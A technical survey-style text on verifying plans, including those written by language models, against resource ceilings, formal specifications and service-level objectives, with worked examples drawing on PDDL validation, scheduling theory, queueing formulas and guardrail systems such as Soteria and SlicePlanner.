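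None of these checks covers the input. Pandey and Küpper fed the planner ten sets of corrupted measurements, including negative counts and physically impossible values, three times each. All 30 plans were valid in form, but six activated handlers for load that didn't exist. In an earlier campaign, a configuration fault had made the core reject every session. Measured session load stayed at zero, but the planner still produced 675 schema-valid decisions. Six simple range and consistency rules detected all ten corruptions without a false alarm in 223 live windows. However, Pandey and Küpper wrote both the rules and the corruptions, and had not yet connected the rules to the live system.

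The study's practical scope is narrow. The handlers are stubs that do no real work, the core itself is never reconfigured, and nobody has measured whether splitting off procedures helps. Each check covers only one decision, so it doesn't stop the system from switching back and forth between modes. This switching happened in 10 of 19 consecutive pairs of windows.

A feasible plan can still be a poor one. When Pandey and Küpper tested four models on ten new scenarios, the models chose the handlers the researchers considered correct in only five or six. A two-clause rule that the researchers extracted from the planner's earlier choices got seven right. They conclude that a language model may be more useful for working out such a rule in advance than for making each decision live.

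### Specifications that run but are wrong

People wrote the table of intents and handlers in the 5G study. When a language model writes the formal specification instead, it can make mistakes that produce no error message. Dantas and colleagues cite an older result from Planetarium, a benchmark for translating prose into PDDL. GPT-4o produced syntactically valid files in 96.1% of cases, but only 24.8% had the right meaning.

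Newer models do far better on problems of this kind. In *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, a 2026 workshop paper, Rosa, Santos and colleagues gave models a correct set of PDDL actions and asked them to write the objects, starting state and goal from a prose description. On 60 Planetarium problems, every final file from Claude Opus 4.7 had the same meaning as the reference.

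Problems with numbers and durations are still difficult, or at least difficult to judge. The pipeline built by Rosa and colleagues accepts a file if it parses, fits the given actions, leads to a plan that the validator VAL confirms, and satisfies a language-model critic. The researchers then compared each file with a human-made reference. These are the results for 60 PDDL 2.1 problems, with one worked example in the prompt:

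| Model | Accepted by the pipeline | Matches the reference |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 73.3% | 6.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 96.7% | 13.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100% | 21.7% |

The gap overstates the error rate by an unknown amount. A literal match requires the same objects, facts, goal and optimisation target, though names may differ, but two files can differ in these and still describe the same problem. On Planetarium, where a program can compare meanings, GPT-5.5, given no example, matched 81.4% of the references literally and 93.2% in meaning. No such program was available for the numeric problems.

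They did find real errors there, including incomplete numeric starting values. If a specification starts the cluster at 12 cores instead of 14, every later total is two cores too low, and a plan that actually peaks at 18 can seem to fit under the resource ceiling. The critic is a weak safeguard against such errors. In a manual audit of 24 files, its verdict matched the human one on 13, and it accepted three of the seven files that misrepresented the task.

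A language model that reviews specifications can make them worse. In *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (Vaccarino, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026), four models reviewed and rewrote their own specifications in three formal languages, breaking 11.8% of the correct ones. The paper's alternative leaves the diagnosis to fixed programs, which check, for instance, whether the number of declared objects matches the text, or whether the goal is unreachable even under relaxed rules. A model then repairs the specific fault, and the system keeps the repair only if the fixed checks find less wrong than before. This method broke 1.3% of the correct specifications and raised accuracy by 8.7 percentage points over self-review. It still can't prove that a specification means what its author intended.

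Human-made references contain errors too. Vaccarino and colleagues found that half of Planetarium's floor-tile problems, 3,086 in all, had descriptions that contradicted their reference files. Claude Opus 4.7's perfect score is hard to reconcile with this finding unless the sample of 60 happened to include none of the faulty problems.

In U-Define, the system by Lee and colleagues, users write the specification by typing rules in plain language and marking each one as hard or soft. A second language model rates the plan from one to five stars on the soft rules. For the hard rules, a small fine-tuned model writes an LTL formula, and the system translates the formula back into plain language for the user to accept or delete. GPT-4 converts the plan into the input language of a model checker, which lists the hard rules that the plan breaks.

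Lee and colleagues report an accuracy of 83.12% for the translated rules and 97.4% for the converted plans. These figures measure how closely the text matches a human version, character by character, which is a poor guide to meaning. For example, one rule required that the cook get a snack during the cooking. The correct formula is $F(\textit{cooking\_active} \wedge \textit{snack\_given})$, but the model wrote $F(\textit{snack\_given})$, which is satisfied even by a plan that serves the snack the next day.

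In 13 of the 36 rules, the model used the wrong name for a fact, such as `mom_external_battery_charger` instead of `mom_takes_battery_charger`. A rule that forbids something under a name that never occurs in the plan can never fail, even if the plan does what the rule was meant to forbid. *Towards an Agentic LLM-based Approach to Requirement Formalization from Unstructured Specifications* (2026) reports the opposite error, in which strict string matching substantially understated the quality of its translations.

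In a study with six professionals, many hard rules didn't fit linear temporal logic (LTL), including a budget of $3,500 and permits that take a month to approve. The system also interpreted "one year" as twelve months when a university administrator meant a nine-month academic year.

### When the limit itself is wrong

Suppose the cluster's 16 physical cores appear to software as 32 virtual ones, and the converter writes 32 as the ceiling. Plan (a) peaks at 22 cores and passes. The checker has worked correctly, since every state satisfies the inequality in the specification. If the true ceiling is $C$ and the specification contains a larger value $C'$, a sound checker accepts otherwise valid plans whose peak $u$ satisfies $C < u \le C'$, though all of them are infeasible. Operators soon notice a ceiling that is too low, because the checker rejects plans they know are fine, but they may not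 notice one that is too high or missing until a plan overloads the system.

Test plans with known verdicts can expose such errors if they go through the whole chain, including the conversion. Plan (c) peaks at 16 cores and must pass. Plan (a) must fail, but it would also fail under a wrong ceiling of 20, so it can't expose that error. A plan that starts two new copies before it stops an old one peaks at 18 cores. If the checker accepts plan (c) and rejects this one, the ceiling in the specification must be at least 16 and below 18. Ozaki and Patel tested their format check similarly, using plans that each broke only one rule, for example by depending on a later task or naming an unknown agent. Such tests can't reveal a missing limit if nobody thought to test for it.

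When a system of record holds a limit, the converter should refer to that record instead of copying the number. For example, the specification can refer to the capacity of a named cluster, and the checker can fetch the value when it runs. This prevents copying errors and keeps the limit current when hardware changes. The record may still be wrong, so range checks like those for the 5G measurements are useful here too.

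Other limits exist only in contracts or in people's heads, and a person has to approve them. Translating a formula back into plain language helps, but the translation can hide an error. If $F(\textit{snack\_given})$ is translated as "the cook must get a snack", a busy user may well accept it. Lee and colleagues recommend showing the original sentence, the formula and the translation side by side, and marking any part of a rule that the model checker can't verify. For a numeric limit, the approver also needs to see the unit, the resources the limit covers and an example of a plan it would reject.

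The professionals in the U-Define study had trouble recalling all their rules and entering them by hand, and most of them asked for reusable templates. A stored set of approved limits would spare them that work.

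## Checking a plan against resource ceilings

Once a plan is a list of actions and its limits are inequalities, a short program can replay the plan without touching the real system. For a plan whose actions run one at a time, the whole procedure is:

```
state = measured state of the system
for each action i in the plan:
    if a precondition of action i is false in state:
        reject, reporting i and the precondition
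    state = state after the effects of action i
    for each resource r:
        if use[r] in state > ceiling[r]:
            reject, reporting i, r and use[r]
if the goal is false in state:
    reject, reporting the goal
accept
```

If a cluster is already well over a ceiling, this program rejects even a plan that stops copies to get back under it, so a practical checker needs an exception for actions that only reduce use.

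### The three update plans, step by step

For the three plans that update service A, the program computes these core totals:

| Actions completed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan (a) | 14 | 16 | 18 | 20 | 22 | 20 | 18 | 16 | 14 |
| Plan (b) | 14 | 12 | 14 | 12 | 14 | 12 | 14 | 12 | 14 |
| Plan (c) | 14 | 16 | 14 | 16 | 14 | 16 | 14 | 16 | 14 |

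The program rejects plan (a) at its second action, when the total reaches 18 cores, two actions before the peak of 22. It accepts plan (b), which never exceeds 14, and plan (c), which reaches but does not exceed the ceiling of 16. The program checks only cores, not how long requests wait while plan (b) has three copies of service A.

A checker that looked only at the final state would accept all three plans, because the last column is 14 in every row. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues point out that many benchmarks for web, software and household agents judge success from the end state, so a run can count as a success despite an illegal action along the way. Li and Kingsford replay every pour but then compare only the goal vessels with their targets. This is harmless in their sample problem, because each vessel can hold 999 litres and there are only 30 litres in total, but a plan for a cluster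 with two free cores could exceed that limit partway through.

### Tasks that overlap

When tasks overlap, the checker applies the scheduling formula from Jain and Wetter. At every time $t$, the running tasks' total use $U_r(t)$ of each resource $r$ must not exceed its capacity $c_r$.

If start times are fixed and each task's resource use is constant while it runs, the checker needs to test only the moments when tasks start. For any time $t$, let $s$ be the latest start among the tasks running at $t$. All of those tasks had started by $s$ and none had finished, so $U_r(s) \ge U_r(t)$. Any violation therefore also occurs at some start, and a plan with a thousand tasks needs at most a thousand tests per resource. If capacity varies, the checker must also test each moment when capacity drops.

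Suppose plan (c) runs on a timetable. Each new copy takes 30 seconds to become ready, and the plan starts the next one when it stops an old one. It starts copies at seconds 0, 30, 60 and 90, with a calculated total of 16 cores each time. But the formula treats a stopped copy's cores as free immediately. If an old copy takes ten seconds to shut down, the cluster needs 18 cores from second 30 to second 40. The description of the stop action should include a duration and release the cores only at the end.

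### How VAL handles numbers and durations

*PDDL2.1* (Fox and Long, 2003) defines precisely when a plan with numbers and durations is valid, and the validator VAL implements this definition. VAL splits each timed action into a start, an end and an *invariant*, a condition that must hold throughout the action. It then sorts all the starts and ends by time and updates facts and quantities at each one, much like the program above.

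VAL tests the invariants halfway between consecutive events. If quantities change only at events, one test covers the whole interval between two events. For example, suppose starting a copy lasts from second 0 to second 30 and requires the machine to stay on, but another action switches the machine off at second 20. The test at second 10 succeeds, and the test at second 25 fails.

Fox and Long also forbid an action from reading a value at the same instant that another action changes it. The timetable for plan (c) breaks this rule at second 30, when the start action reads the core count as the stop action lowers it. VAL accepts the plan only if a small gap separates the two actions. The plan must therefore specify which comes first, whereas the summation formula treats the stop as first.

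PDDL3, a later version of PDDL, has an "always" constraint that lets you write the core ceiling once for the whole plan instead of in every action that adds cores. King's College London's page on VAL lists PDDL3 among the languages VAL supports.

Plans give times as decimals with limited precision, so VAL compares numbers with a small tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.01, VAL could accept a load of 16.005 kilowatts under a ceiling of 16. An operator can compensate by lowering the ceiling by the tolerance. The problem doesn't arise when cores are counted in whole numbers.

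Some quantities, such as the charge of a battery, change during an action. Testing the value at both ends of the action is enough if the change follows a straight line, but not if it follows a curve. Howey, Long and Fox (2004), in *VAL*, describe a plan that requires $t^4 - 3t + 1 > 0$ between times 0 and 3. The expression equals 1 at the beginning and 73 at the end, but $-1$ at time 1. VAL therefore looks for the points where such an expression crosses zero.

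Finding every crossing is difficult in general. In *The Automatic Validation Tool for PDDL2.1*, Howey and Long (2003) guaranteed a verdict from their validator, VAL, only if all continuous changes were linear, or if they were polynomial and no invariant contained a polynomial above degree two. A year later, VAL also handled some exponential functions, which the team needed to model the battery of the Mars lander Beagle 2. It solved some other equations numerically. Those solutions are approximate, so a hard ceiling needs a safety margin there too.

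VAL is a complicated program, and a bug in it could let an infeasible plan through. Abdulaziz and Koller (2022), in *Formal Semantics and Formally Verified Validation for Temporal Planning*, built a validator for timed plans and used the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL to prove that it accepts exactly the plans that are valid under their formal definition. On plans for problems from a 2014 planning competition, the validator always agreed with VAL and never took more than a second. It uses exact fractions, so it needs no tolerance. But it supports only true-or-false facts, so it can't check a core ceiling. The proof also doesn't cover the code that reads the input files.

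### Free capacity that a plan can't use

The running example treats the cluster's 16 cores as a single pool. Suppose they belong to three machines with 5, 5 and 6 cores. The seven running copies use 4, 4 and 6 of them, which leaves one free core on each of two machines. Plan (c) can't start its first new copy, which needs two cores on the same machine, even though the total would be exactly 16. Plan (b) still works, because stopping an old copy frees two cores on one machine. To catch the problem with plan (c), the checker needs a separate ceiling for each machine, and the plan has to specify the machine for each copy. If the cluster's scheduler chooses the machines, the checker has to reproduce its choices or test every possible placement.

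Using more of one resource can also increase use of another. Suppose each copy of service A opens ten connections to a database that allows 45. The usual four copies use 40, but plan (c) briefly runs five copies and needs 50. The checker can catch this by tracking connections as a second quantity. Other dependencies can't be checked by adding up amounts. In the liquid-mixing problems, for example, a checker has to recompute the whole mixture after every pour.

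### How a shorter task can break a plan

Uncertain durations are easy to handle when start times are fixed. The checker assumes the longest possible duration for each task, because a task that finishes early only frees resources sooner.

Many systems use *list scheduling* instead of fixing start times. Whenever a processor becomes idle, it takes the first runnable task on an ordered list (Garey and Graham, 1975, *Bounds for Multiprocessor Scheduling with Resource Constraints*). Under this rule, testing only the longest durations is not enough, because shorter tasks can make the whole set take longer to finish, according to *Greed in resource scheduling* (1989). The same paper says that fewer dependencies between tasks can also cause this. Graham (1966), in *Bounds for Certain Multiprocessing Anomalies*, studied cases in which adding processors makes a fixed set of tasks take longer.

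Suppose two workers share 16 GB of memory and take jobs from this list, in this order:

| Job | Waits for | Longest duration | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export | nothing | 2 minutes | 4 GB |
| Backup | nothing | 3 minutes | 4 GB |
| Rebuild 1 | backup | 5 minutes | 9 GB |
| Rebuild 2 | backup | 5 minutes | 9 GB |
| Archive | export | 10 minutes | 4 GB |

If every job takes its longest time, the export finishes at minute 2. The rebuilds are still waiting for the backup, so the free worker starts the archive, which runs until minute 12. The other worker runs the two rebuilds in sequence from minute 3 to minute 13. Memory peaks at 13 GB, and everything fits into a 15-minute maintenance window.

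The plan breaks both limits if the backup takes two minutes instead of three. Both workers become free at minute 2, and the two rebuilds start together because they are ahead of the archive on the list. Together they need 18 GB, which exceeds the ceiling. Even if there were enough memory, the archive couldn't start until minute 7 and would finish at minute 17, after the window closes.

The operator could fix the start times, with the archive at minute 2 and the rebuilds at minutes 3 and 8. An early finish then leaves a worker idle but can't change which jobs overlap. If the workers must keep taking jobs from the list, the checker can ignore durations and assume that any two jobs may overlap unless one waits for the other. It would then find that the two rebuilds may overlap and reject the plan. This check is sound for memory, but it also rejects plans whose conflicting jobs would never run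 at the same time.

The finishing time has a similar bound. With $m$ workers, whenever at least one of them is idle, another is running a job from one particular chain of dependent jobs. If $W$ is the total work and $C$ is the length of the longest chain, the schedule therefore takes at most

$$\frac{W}{m} + \left(1 - \frac{1}{m}\right) C.$$

Here $W$ is 25 minutes and $C$ is 12, so the bound is 18.5 minutes. If jobs take less time, $W$ and $C$ can only fall, so the bound still holds. The bound exceeds the 15-minute window, so it doesn't guarantee that the jobs will fit. It also assumes that workers never wait for memory, and such waits would make the schedule longer.

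### Proving a plan with branches

Suppose plan (c) tests each new copy and, if it is unhealthy, starts a replacement before removing the failed one. If every copy is healthy, the total never exceeds 16 cores, but a single failure raises it to 18, which simulating only the expected run would miss. A checker can simulate every run when there are only a few yes-or-no outcomes, but not when a branch depends on a number that could take any value.

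Soteria, a system built by He and colleagues, proves statements about all runs of a plan. It represents the plan as a graph whose states are linked by tool calls. Conditions on the data collected so far, called *guards*, determine which link to follow. For each state $s$, Soteria derives a formula $\Sigma(s)$ that describes every combination of values possible there, based on the guards passed on the way and the results guaranteed by the tools' contracts. It then generates *verification conditions*, logical statements that must be true if the plan is correct, and the program verifier Dafny tries to prove them.

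One group of conditions covers tool contracts. If a plan calls a tool in state $s$ under guard $g$, and the tool requires $P$, Dafny must prove

$$\Sigma(s) \wedge g \Rightarrow P.$$

In the update, the state after an unhealthy start would include 16 cores in use. The tool that starts a copy would require current use plus 2 to be at most 16. The state doesn't imply that this requirement is met, so Soteria would reject the plan even though the unhealthy start may never happen.

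Soteria also checks that the plan can always make progress. Every state must be reachable, and in every state that isn't an end point, at least one guard must be true. A plan with one branch for bookings less than 24 hours old and another for bookings more than 24 hours old fails this check, because it gets stuck when a booking is exactly 24 hours old.

Policy rules concern the order of calls and the data passed between them. To check them, the proof keeps a log of the calls on each path, with their inputs and results. He and colleagues give the example of an airline that allows a cancellation only after a check that no flight in the reservation has been flown. A faulty plan looks up the reservation, works out its age and cancels it if it is at most 24 hours old. At the end of that path, the log contains a cancellation but no check for flown flights, so the proof fails before any tool runs.

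He and colleagues tested Soteria on 207 tasks with four models and recorded no violations of the formal rules. The best comparison system avoided violations on 93% of tasks. With Claude Opus 4.6, Soteria completed 88.0% of airline tasks without breaking a rule, compared with 56.0% for the best alternative. On retail tasks, it completed 90.4%, compared with 46.5%. It completed only 18.6% of a set of file and terminal tasks. The same model without any guardrail completed 30.2% of them, but only 11.6% without a violation.

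Verifying the plan with proofs alone reduced violations only from 13 to 10 with GPT-5.4-mini on the airline tasks, and from 27 to 24 with Gemini 3 Flash. The model that carries out the plan may depart from it, and violations fell to zero only when a monitor also checked each call during execution. He and colleagues counted violations using the same formulas that the monitor enforces, and they corrected and extended those formulas while auditing the results. The result therefore shows that enforcement works for correctly formalised rules, but not whether it works for others.

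Writing the 98 formulas for the three benchmarks took a few hours per benchmark. On the airline tasks, Soteria makes a new plan at every turn of the conversation, which raised the average cost of model calls from about 3 to 12.5 cents per task with GPT-5.4-mini and from 32 to 80 cents with Claude Opus 4.6. On the file and terminal tasks, which need only one plan, the cost with Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 97 to 43 cents. Median planning time was between 0.4 and 2.7 seconds per turn, depending on the model.

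The guarantee can fail on a shared cluster even if every tool satisfies its contract, as the proof assumes. The contract "starting a copy adds two cores and changes nothing else" describes the tool correctly, but the proof also assumes that the core total stays the same between calls, and another team can change it. Soteria also rejects any plan that loops back to an earlier state, so the author of plan (c) would have to write out each of its four rounds.

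### Simulation, model checking and proof compared

A model checker also covers every run, but it has to explore the reachable states, and 20 yes-or-no facts allow about a million of them. Abdulaziz and Koller describe an earlier method that translates a timed plan into temporal logic for model checking, and they object that its users have to trust both the translation and the model checker.

| | Simulation | Model checking | Deductive proof |
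|---|---|---|---|
| What it covers | one run from one starting state | every run of a finite model | every run, even with unlimited ranges of values |
| What a failure yields | the first bad step | a run that breaks the rule | a condition the prover could not prove |
| Main cost | time proportional to the plan's length | memory and time for all reachable states | contracts written in advance, and proofs that may not finish |

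A failed proof is harder to interpret than a failed simulation because the plan may be wrong or the prover may have run out of time. Soteria limits the prover to ten seconds per state. Rejecting the plan in both cases is sound but not complete, since some valid plans may be rejected.

Simulation is enough for the three update plans. Each runs once from a known starting state, so a proof would only add work. Proof is more useful for procedures that run many times with different inputs. Soteria keeps a library of small plans, such as the one for cancelling a reservation, and proves each one once. A larger plan can then call them like tools, and Dafny checks only that their contracts fit together. With this library, 65 of 68 plans passed verification within the permitted retries, compared with 38 of 60 when GPT-5.4-mini had to write each plan from scratch.

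## Predicting whether a plan will meet a service-level agreement

Plan (b) uses the fewest cores of the three update plans, but it leaves service A with only three copies while each new copy starts. Replaying the plan can't show whether 99% of requests will still wait at most 50 milliseconds, because that also depends on future traffic.

### The measuring period and the forecast

Whether a plan meets an SLO can depend on the length of the measuring period. At 240 requests a second, service A receives 14,400 requests a minute, of which 144 may wait too long under the SLO. Over an hour, 8,640 may. A plan that delays 450 requests in one minute breaks a per-minute objective but can still meet an hourly one. The calculations below assume that the operator measures each minute separately.

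Punniyamoorthy, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *An SLO Driven and Cost-Aware Autoscaling Framework for Kubernetes*, argue that processor and memory use correlate only weakly with the service quality that users see. A program that adds copies of a service when processors get busy therefore often reacts after requests have slowed down. Their program also tracks response times and backlogs. In their tests, it violated the service-level objective (SLO) for 870 seconds, compared with 1,280 seconds for the standard Kubernetes autoscaler.

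NVIDIA's *Planner* is a program that adjusts the number of workers serving a language model to meet latency targets within a fixed budget of graphics processors. It forecasts the load and updates the number of workers every 180 seconds by default. The operator can choose among several forecasting methods, the simplest of which assumes that the next period will be like the current one.

### A queueing formula for service A

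Queueing theory predicts waiting times from a few average rates. Its standard model for several identical servers is the M/M/c queue. Requests arrive independently at an average rate $\lambda$, form a single line for $c$ servers, and go to the first one free. Each server handles $\mu$ requests a second on average, and service times follow an exponential distribution, so most are short and a few are several times the average.

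Two quantities describe the load. The first, $a = \lambda/\mu$, is the average number of busy servers, and the second, $\rho = \lambda/(c\mu)$, is the share of time that each server is busy. If $\rho$ is 1 or more, the queue grows without limit. Otherwise, the probability that a new request has to wait is given by Erlang's formula, which *Spatial Prefix Caching for Wireless Edge LLM Inference* (2026) derives in an appendix:

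$$P_{\text{wait}} = \frac{\dfrac{a^c}{c!\,(1-\rho)}}{\displaystyle\sum_{n=0}^{c-1}\frac{a^n}{n!} + \dfrac{a^c}{c!\,(1-\rho)}}.$$

The probability of waiting longer than $w$ seconds is then

$$P(W > w) = P_{\text{wait}}\; e^{-(c\mu - \lambda)\,w}.$$

Setting this to 0.01 gives the 99th-percentile wait, $w_{99} = \ln(100\,P_{\text{wait}})/(c\mu - \lambda)$.

For service A, $\lambda = 240$ and $\mu = 100$, so $a = 2.4$. With four copies, $\rho = 0.6$. The sum in the denominator is $1 + 2.4 + 2.88 + 2.304 = 8.584$, and the other term is 3.456. The waiting probability is therefore $3.456/12.04 \approx 0.287$, and the 99th-percentile wait is $\ln(28.7)/160$ seconds, or about 21 milliseconds.

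With three copies, $\rho$ rises to 0.8, the waiting probability to 0.647 and the 99th-percentile wait to about 70 milliseconds. The average wait is only 11 milliseconds, so a plan with three copies would pass a check on the average wait.

Plan (b) runs on three copies for about two minutes, because each of its four rounds takes 30 seconds. During that time, 3.2% of requests wait longer than 50 milliseconds. That is about 460 a minute, and the SLO permits only 144, so plan (b) breaks it. Plan (c) keeps at least four copies running and meets the SLO. Plan (a) would meet it too but exceeds the core ceiling, so only plan (c) satisfies both limits. If the operator measured the SLO over an hour, plan (b) would meet it, with about 1,000 late requests out of an allowance of 8,640.

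The formula applies only once the queue has settled into a steady pattern. At these rates that happens within about a second, a small part of a 30-second round. For a service that handles a few long jobs an hour, the update could end before the queue settles.

The predicted wait is very sensitive to the forecast, as these 99th-percentile waits show:

| Requests per second | Three copies | Four copies |
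|---|---|---|
| 220 | 50 ms | 17 ms |
| 240 | 70 ms | 21 ms |
| 260 | 108 ms | 25 ms |
| 280 | 224 ms | 31 ms |
| 300 | no limit | 39 ms |

Plan (b) just meets the SLO if traffic is 8% lower than forecast, so an operator could run it at a quieter hour. Four copies keep the wait below 50 milliseconds until traffic reaches about 319 requests a second, a third above the forecast.

### Bursts and irregular service times

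Requests often arrive in bursts. One web page can trigger dozens of requests, scheduled jobs start on the hour, and clients resend requests that take too long. The M/M/c model assumes that arrivals are independent, so it underestimates the waits that these bursts cause.

Suppose service A's traffic follows the pattern in Google's example, with 480 requests arriving at a steady rate during every even second and none during the odd ones. Four copies can handle only 400 requests a second, so the queue grows throughout each even second, and a request that arrives $t$ seconds into it waits about $0.2t$ seconds. Every request after the first quarter of a second waits longer than 50 milliseconds. Three quarters of all requests therefore miss the target, whereas the formula predicts one in ten thousand. With this traffic, plan (c) also breaks the SLO.

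The formula can also be too pessimistic. If requests arrived at perfectly even intervals and each took exactly 10 milliseconds, three copies would handle 240 a second with no waiting, and plan (b) would meet the agreement.

Irregular service times lengthen queues too. In a worked example in *Queueing Problems with Solutions*, the 90th-percentile wait is about one and a half times as long when service times follow a more irregular distribution than the exponential. Nobody has found a general exact formula for several servers with arbitrary service times. *Spatial Prefix Caching for Wireless Edge LLM Inference* calls Erlang's formula a convenient approximation for language-model servers, which process requests in changing batches, and recommends checking the formula against recorded traffic and replacing it if it doesn't fit.

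Many SLOs cover the whole response time, not just the wait. *LaSS* (2021), a system that runs small programs on servers near their users, subtracts the 99th-percentile service time from the deadline, then uses a queueing model to find how many containers are needed to keep the wait within the remaining time. If service times are exponential and average 10 milliseconds, 1% of requests take more than 46 milliseconds to serve, so a 100-millisecond deadline leaves 54 milliseconds for waiting. This split is usually cautious, but without further assumptions it guarantees the deadline for only 98% of requests, because 1% may wait too long and a different 1% may take too long to serve.

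*Compass* (2026) switches between faster and slower configurations of an AI service. It splits the deadline in a similar way but estimates the wait more roughly, by multiplying the number of requests in the queue by the average service time. The estimate is exact if every request takes the same time. If service times are exponentially distributed, ten queued requests that average 10 milliseconds each give an estimate of 100 milliseconds, but the actual wait exceeds 157 milliseconds about 5% of the time.

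### A delay bound for every packet

An operator who needs a limit on every delay, not just 99% of them, can use *network calculus*, which replaces probabilities with worst cases. It needs two guarantees. The first limits the traffic: in any interval of $t$ seconds, a source sends at most $b + rt$ bits, where $b$ is the largest burst and $r$ the long-term rate. The second sets a minimum level of service: after a delay of at most $T$, the server transmits at a rate of at least $R$. If $r \le R$ and the server handles traffic in order of arrival, no bit is delayed by more than

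$$T + \frac{b}{R}.$$

The worst case is a full burst at time 0. The server may do nothing until $T$ and then needs $b/R$ seconds to clear the burst. A bit that arrives at a later time $t$ waits for at most $b + rt$ bits, including itself, so it leaves by $T + (b + rt)/R$. Its delay is at most $T + b/R - t(1 - r/R)$, which is no longer than the delay at time 0.

For a burst of 40 kilobits, a rate $R$ of 10 megabits a second and a latency $T$ of 2 milliseconds, clearing the burst takes 4 milliseconds, and adding the latency gives a bound of 6 milliseconds. The long-term rate doesn't affect the bound as long as it is at most 10 megabits a second.

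When traffic passes through several servers, adding up their separate bounds gives a higher total than necessary. For example, if a source with a long-term rate of 5 megabits a second sends traffic through two servers like this one, the first server has a bound of 6 milliseconds. Bits can pile up during the first server's latency, so the second may receive a burst of 50 kilobits and has a bound of 7 milliseconds. The sum is 13 milliseconds, but the second server doesn't have to clear the whole burst again once the first has spread it out. Treating the two as a single server with a latency of 4 milliseconds and a rate of 10 megabits a second gives a bound of 8 milliseconds.

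Something has to enforce the traffic limit, usually a device at the network's edge that drops or delays anything above it. If the device delays the excess, that delay must be added to the bound. The service guarantee must also hold, which is realistic for a reserved network link but harder for a program whose running time varies. A similar bound for service A would require a cap on each client's bursts and a fixed maximum processing time for every request. Without those, an operator can only make a statistical prediction.

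### Simulating the plan under realistic traffic

A simulator doesn't need the queueing formula's simplifying assumptions, so it can include bursts, irregular service times and slow starts. To test plan (c), it replays recorded arrival times, assigns each request to a free copy and changes the number of copies when the plan calls for it. A *digital twin* is a simulator that engineers keep updating with measurements from the real system.

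Each simulation run covers only one possible course of events, so a check needs many runs. If 300 simulated minutes pass without a violation, the $3/n$ rule for independent trials gives an upper bound of about 1% on the share of minutes that break the SLO. This bound applies only to traffic like the simulated traffic.

Tan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Safe and Adaptive Cloud Healing*, use a learned simulator to check a language model's plans for repairing cloud faults. Their system, PASE, has four steps:

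1. A language model turns logs, measurements and alarms into a description of the fault.
2. A fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B, a small model from 2023, writes a plan from a library of actions, such as restarting a service, adding capacity or rerouting traffic. Successful plans have 3.2 steps on average.
3. A neural network trained on past recoveries predicts the system's state and the change in its health indicators after each step.
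4. PASE computes a score from the end of the simulated run and executes the plan if the score exceeds a threshold. Otherwise, it can try again with a refined prompt, or log the case for later analysis.

The score for a plan $\Pi$ with $K$ steps is

$$F(\Pi) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\lambda_1\,\text{Risk}(\hat{s}_{t+K}) + \lambda_2\,\text{Severity}(\widehat{\Delta H}_{t+K})\right].$$

The score adds a risk term, which covers resource violations, to a severity term, which covers whatever remains of the fault. A plan that repairs the fault well can therefore pass despite a higher risk of exceeding a ceiling. Both terms refer to the end of the plan, so a peak halfway through, like the 22 cores of plan (a), doesn't directly affect the score. PASE would also need a separate prediction to check an SLO like service A's, because the score isn't a latency percentile.

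The check helped in tests on faults injected into the cloud software OpenStack. Without it, PASE's safety score fell from 0.89 to 0.58, while its average recovery time rose only from 72 to 77 seconds. The printed results don't support the abstract's claim that PASE cuts recovery time by over 40%. The competing methods took between 85 and 115 seconds, so the reduction was between 15% and 37%.

The simulation that Tan and colleagues describe as verification is a prediction, and the learned model sometimes ranks plans wrongly. Its AUC is 0.92, which means it gives a randomly chosen feasible plan a better score than a randomly chosen infeasible one about 92% of the time. No threshold can therefore separate all feasible plans from all infeasible ones. Tan and colleagues also warn that the system may still produce risky plans for very rare faults, where it has little experience to learn from.

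### How SlicePlanner checks a change to a mobile network

A full simulation may be too slow for a controller that makes a decision every second. A surrogate model is faster because it learns from past records to predict the result directly. It can also predict a range, in which case a conservative checker uses the worse end.

*SlicePlanner* (Al-Chaab, Younis and Pompili, 2026) applies this to *network slicing*, which divides one mobile network into virtual networks for different uses. The simulated radio cell has 26 devices in three slices: broadband, low-latency services and simple machines such as sensors. Every slice must get at least 2 megabits a second. Latency may be at most 10 milliseconds on the low-latency slice and 100 on the other two. SlicePlanner checks both limits against averages over five control intervals rather than percentiles, so a compliant slice can still have slow individual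 packets.

The system can change transmission power and the bandwidth in each direction, with five possible levels for each. It changes one setting at a time. When a slice violates its SLA or keeps getting worse, the surrogate predicts the throughput and latency of every slice at each level of the affected setting. Each prediction has a lower, a middle and an upper estimate. Training penalizes the upper estimate more for being too low than for being too high. For example, if the upper estimate is meant to exceed the true latency 95% of the time, the penalty for being one millisecond too low is 19 times the penalty for being one millisecond too high.

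A candidate $v$ passes the SLA check only if, for every slice $s$,

$$\hat{R}_s^-(v) \ge R_s^{\min} \quad\text{and}\quad \hat{L}_s^+(v) \le L_s^{\max}.$$

Here $\hat{R}_s^-$ is the lower throughput estimate and $\hat{L}_s^+$ is the upper latency estimate. A setting with a predicted latency of 8 milliseconds and an upper estimate of 11 is therefore not acceptable for the low-latency slice. The ranking is based on the middle estimates and gives equal weight to improvements in throughput and latency.

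The candidate must also agree with rules that SlicePlanner extracts from past measurements, for example about how throughput depends on bandwidth or how slices compete for capacity. A solver checks whether the facts about the candidate are consistent with these rules, and the system rejects the candidate if they aren't.

This rule check is less cautious than the SLA check. Al-Chaab and colleagues represent predicted throughput and latency as ranges, and the rule check uses a satisfiability test that passes a candidate if any value in the range fits the rules. For example, if a rule limits total throughput to 60 megabits a second and the prediction is 55 to 70, the candidate passes because 58 is possible. A wider range therefore makes the rule check easier to pass, but the SLA check harder. A stricter version would reject the candidate if the solver found any value in the range that broke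 a rule.

The language model, Llama 3.1, receives the current measurements, the ranked candidates and the rules in plain language, then selects a candidate and writes the command in a fixed format. It doesn't predict latency, and its selection must pass the checks before reaching the network. The model also responds faster when choosing from a short list than when generating an action from scratch.

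It is unclear how much the language model adds, because no experiment removes it and leaves the rest of the system intact. The paper also defines the selected action as the feasible candidate with the highest predicted gain, which a program can find without a language model.

After a change, a second component waits for the network to settle and measures the result. It keeps the change if the combined measure of throughput and latency has improved and every slice meets its SLA. If the measure has not improved, or if another slice has got worse, it restores the previous setting. It also tracks how often measurements contradict the learned rules, and starts rebuilding the rules from newer data when they do so in at least three of the last ten intervals.

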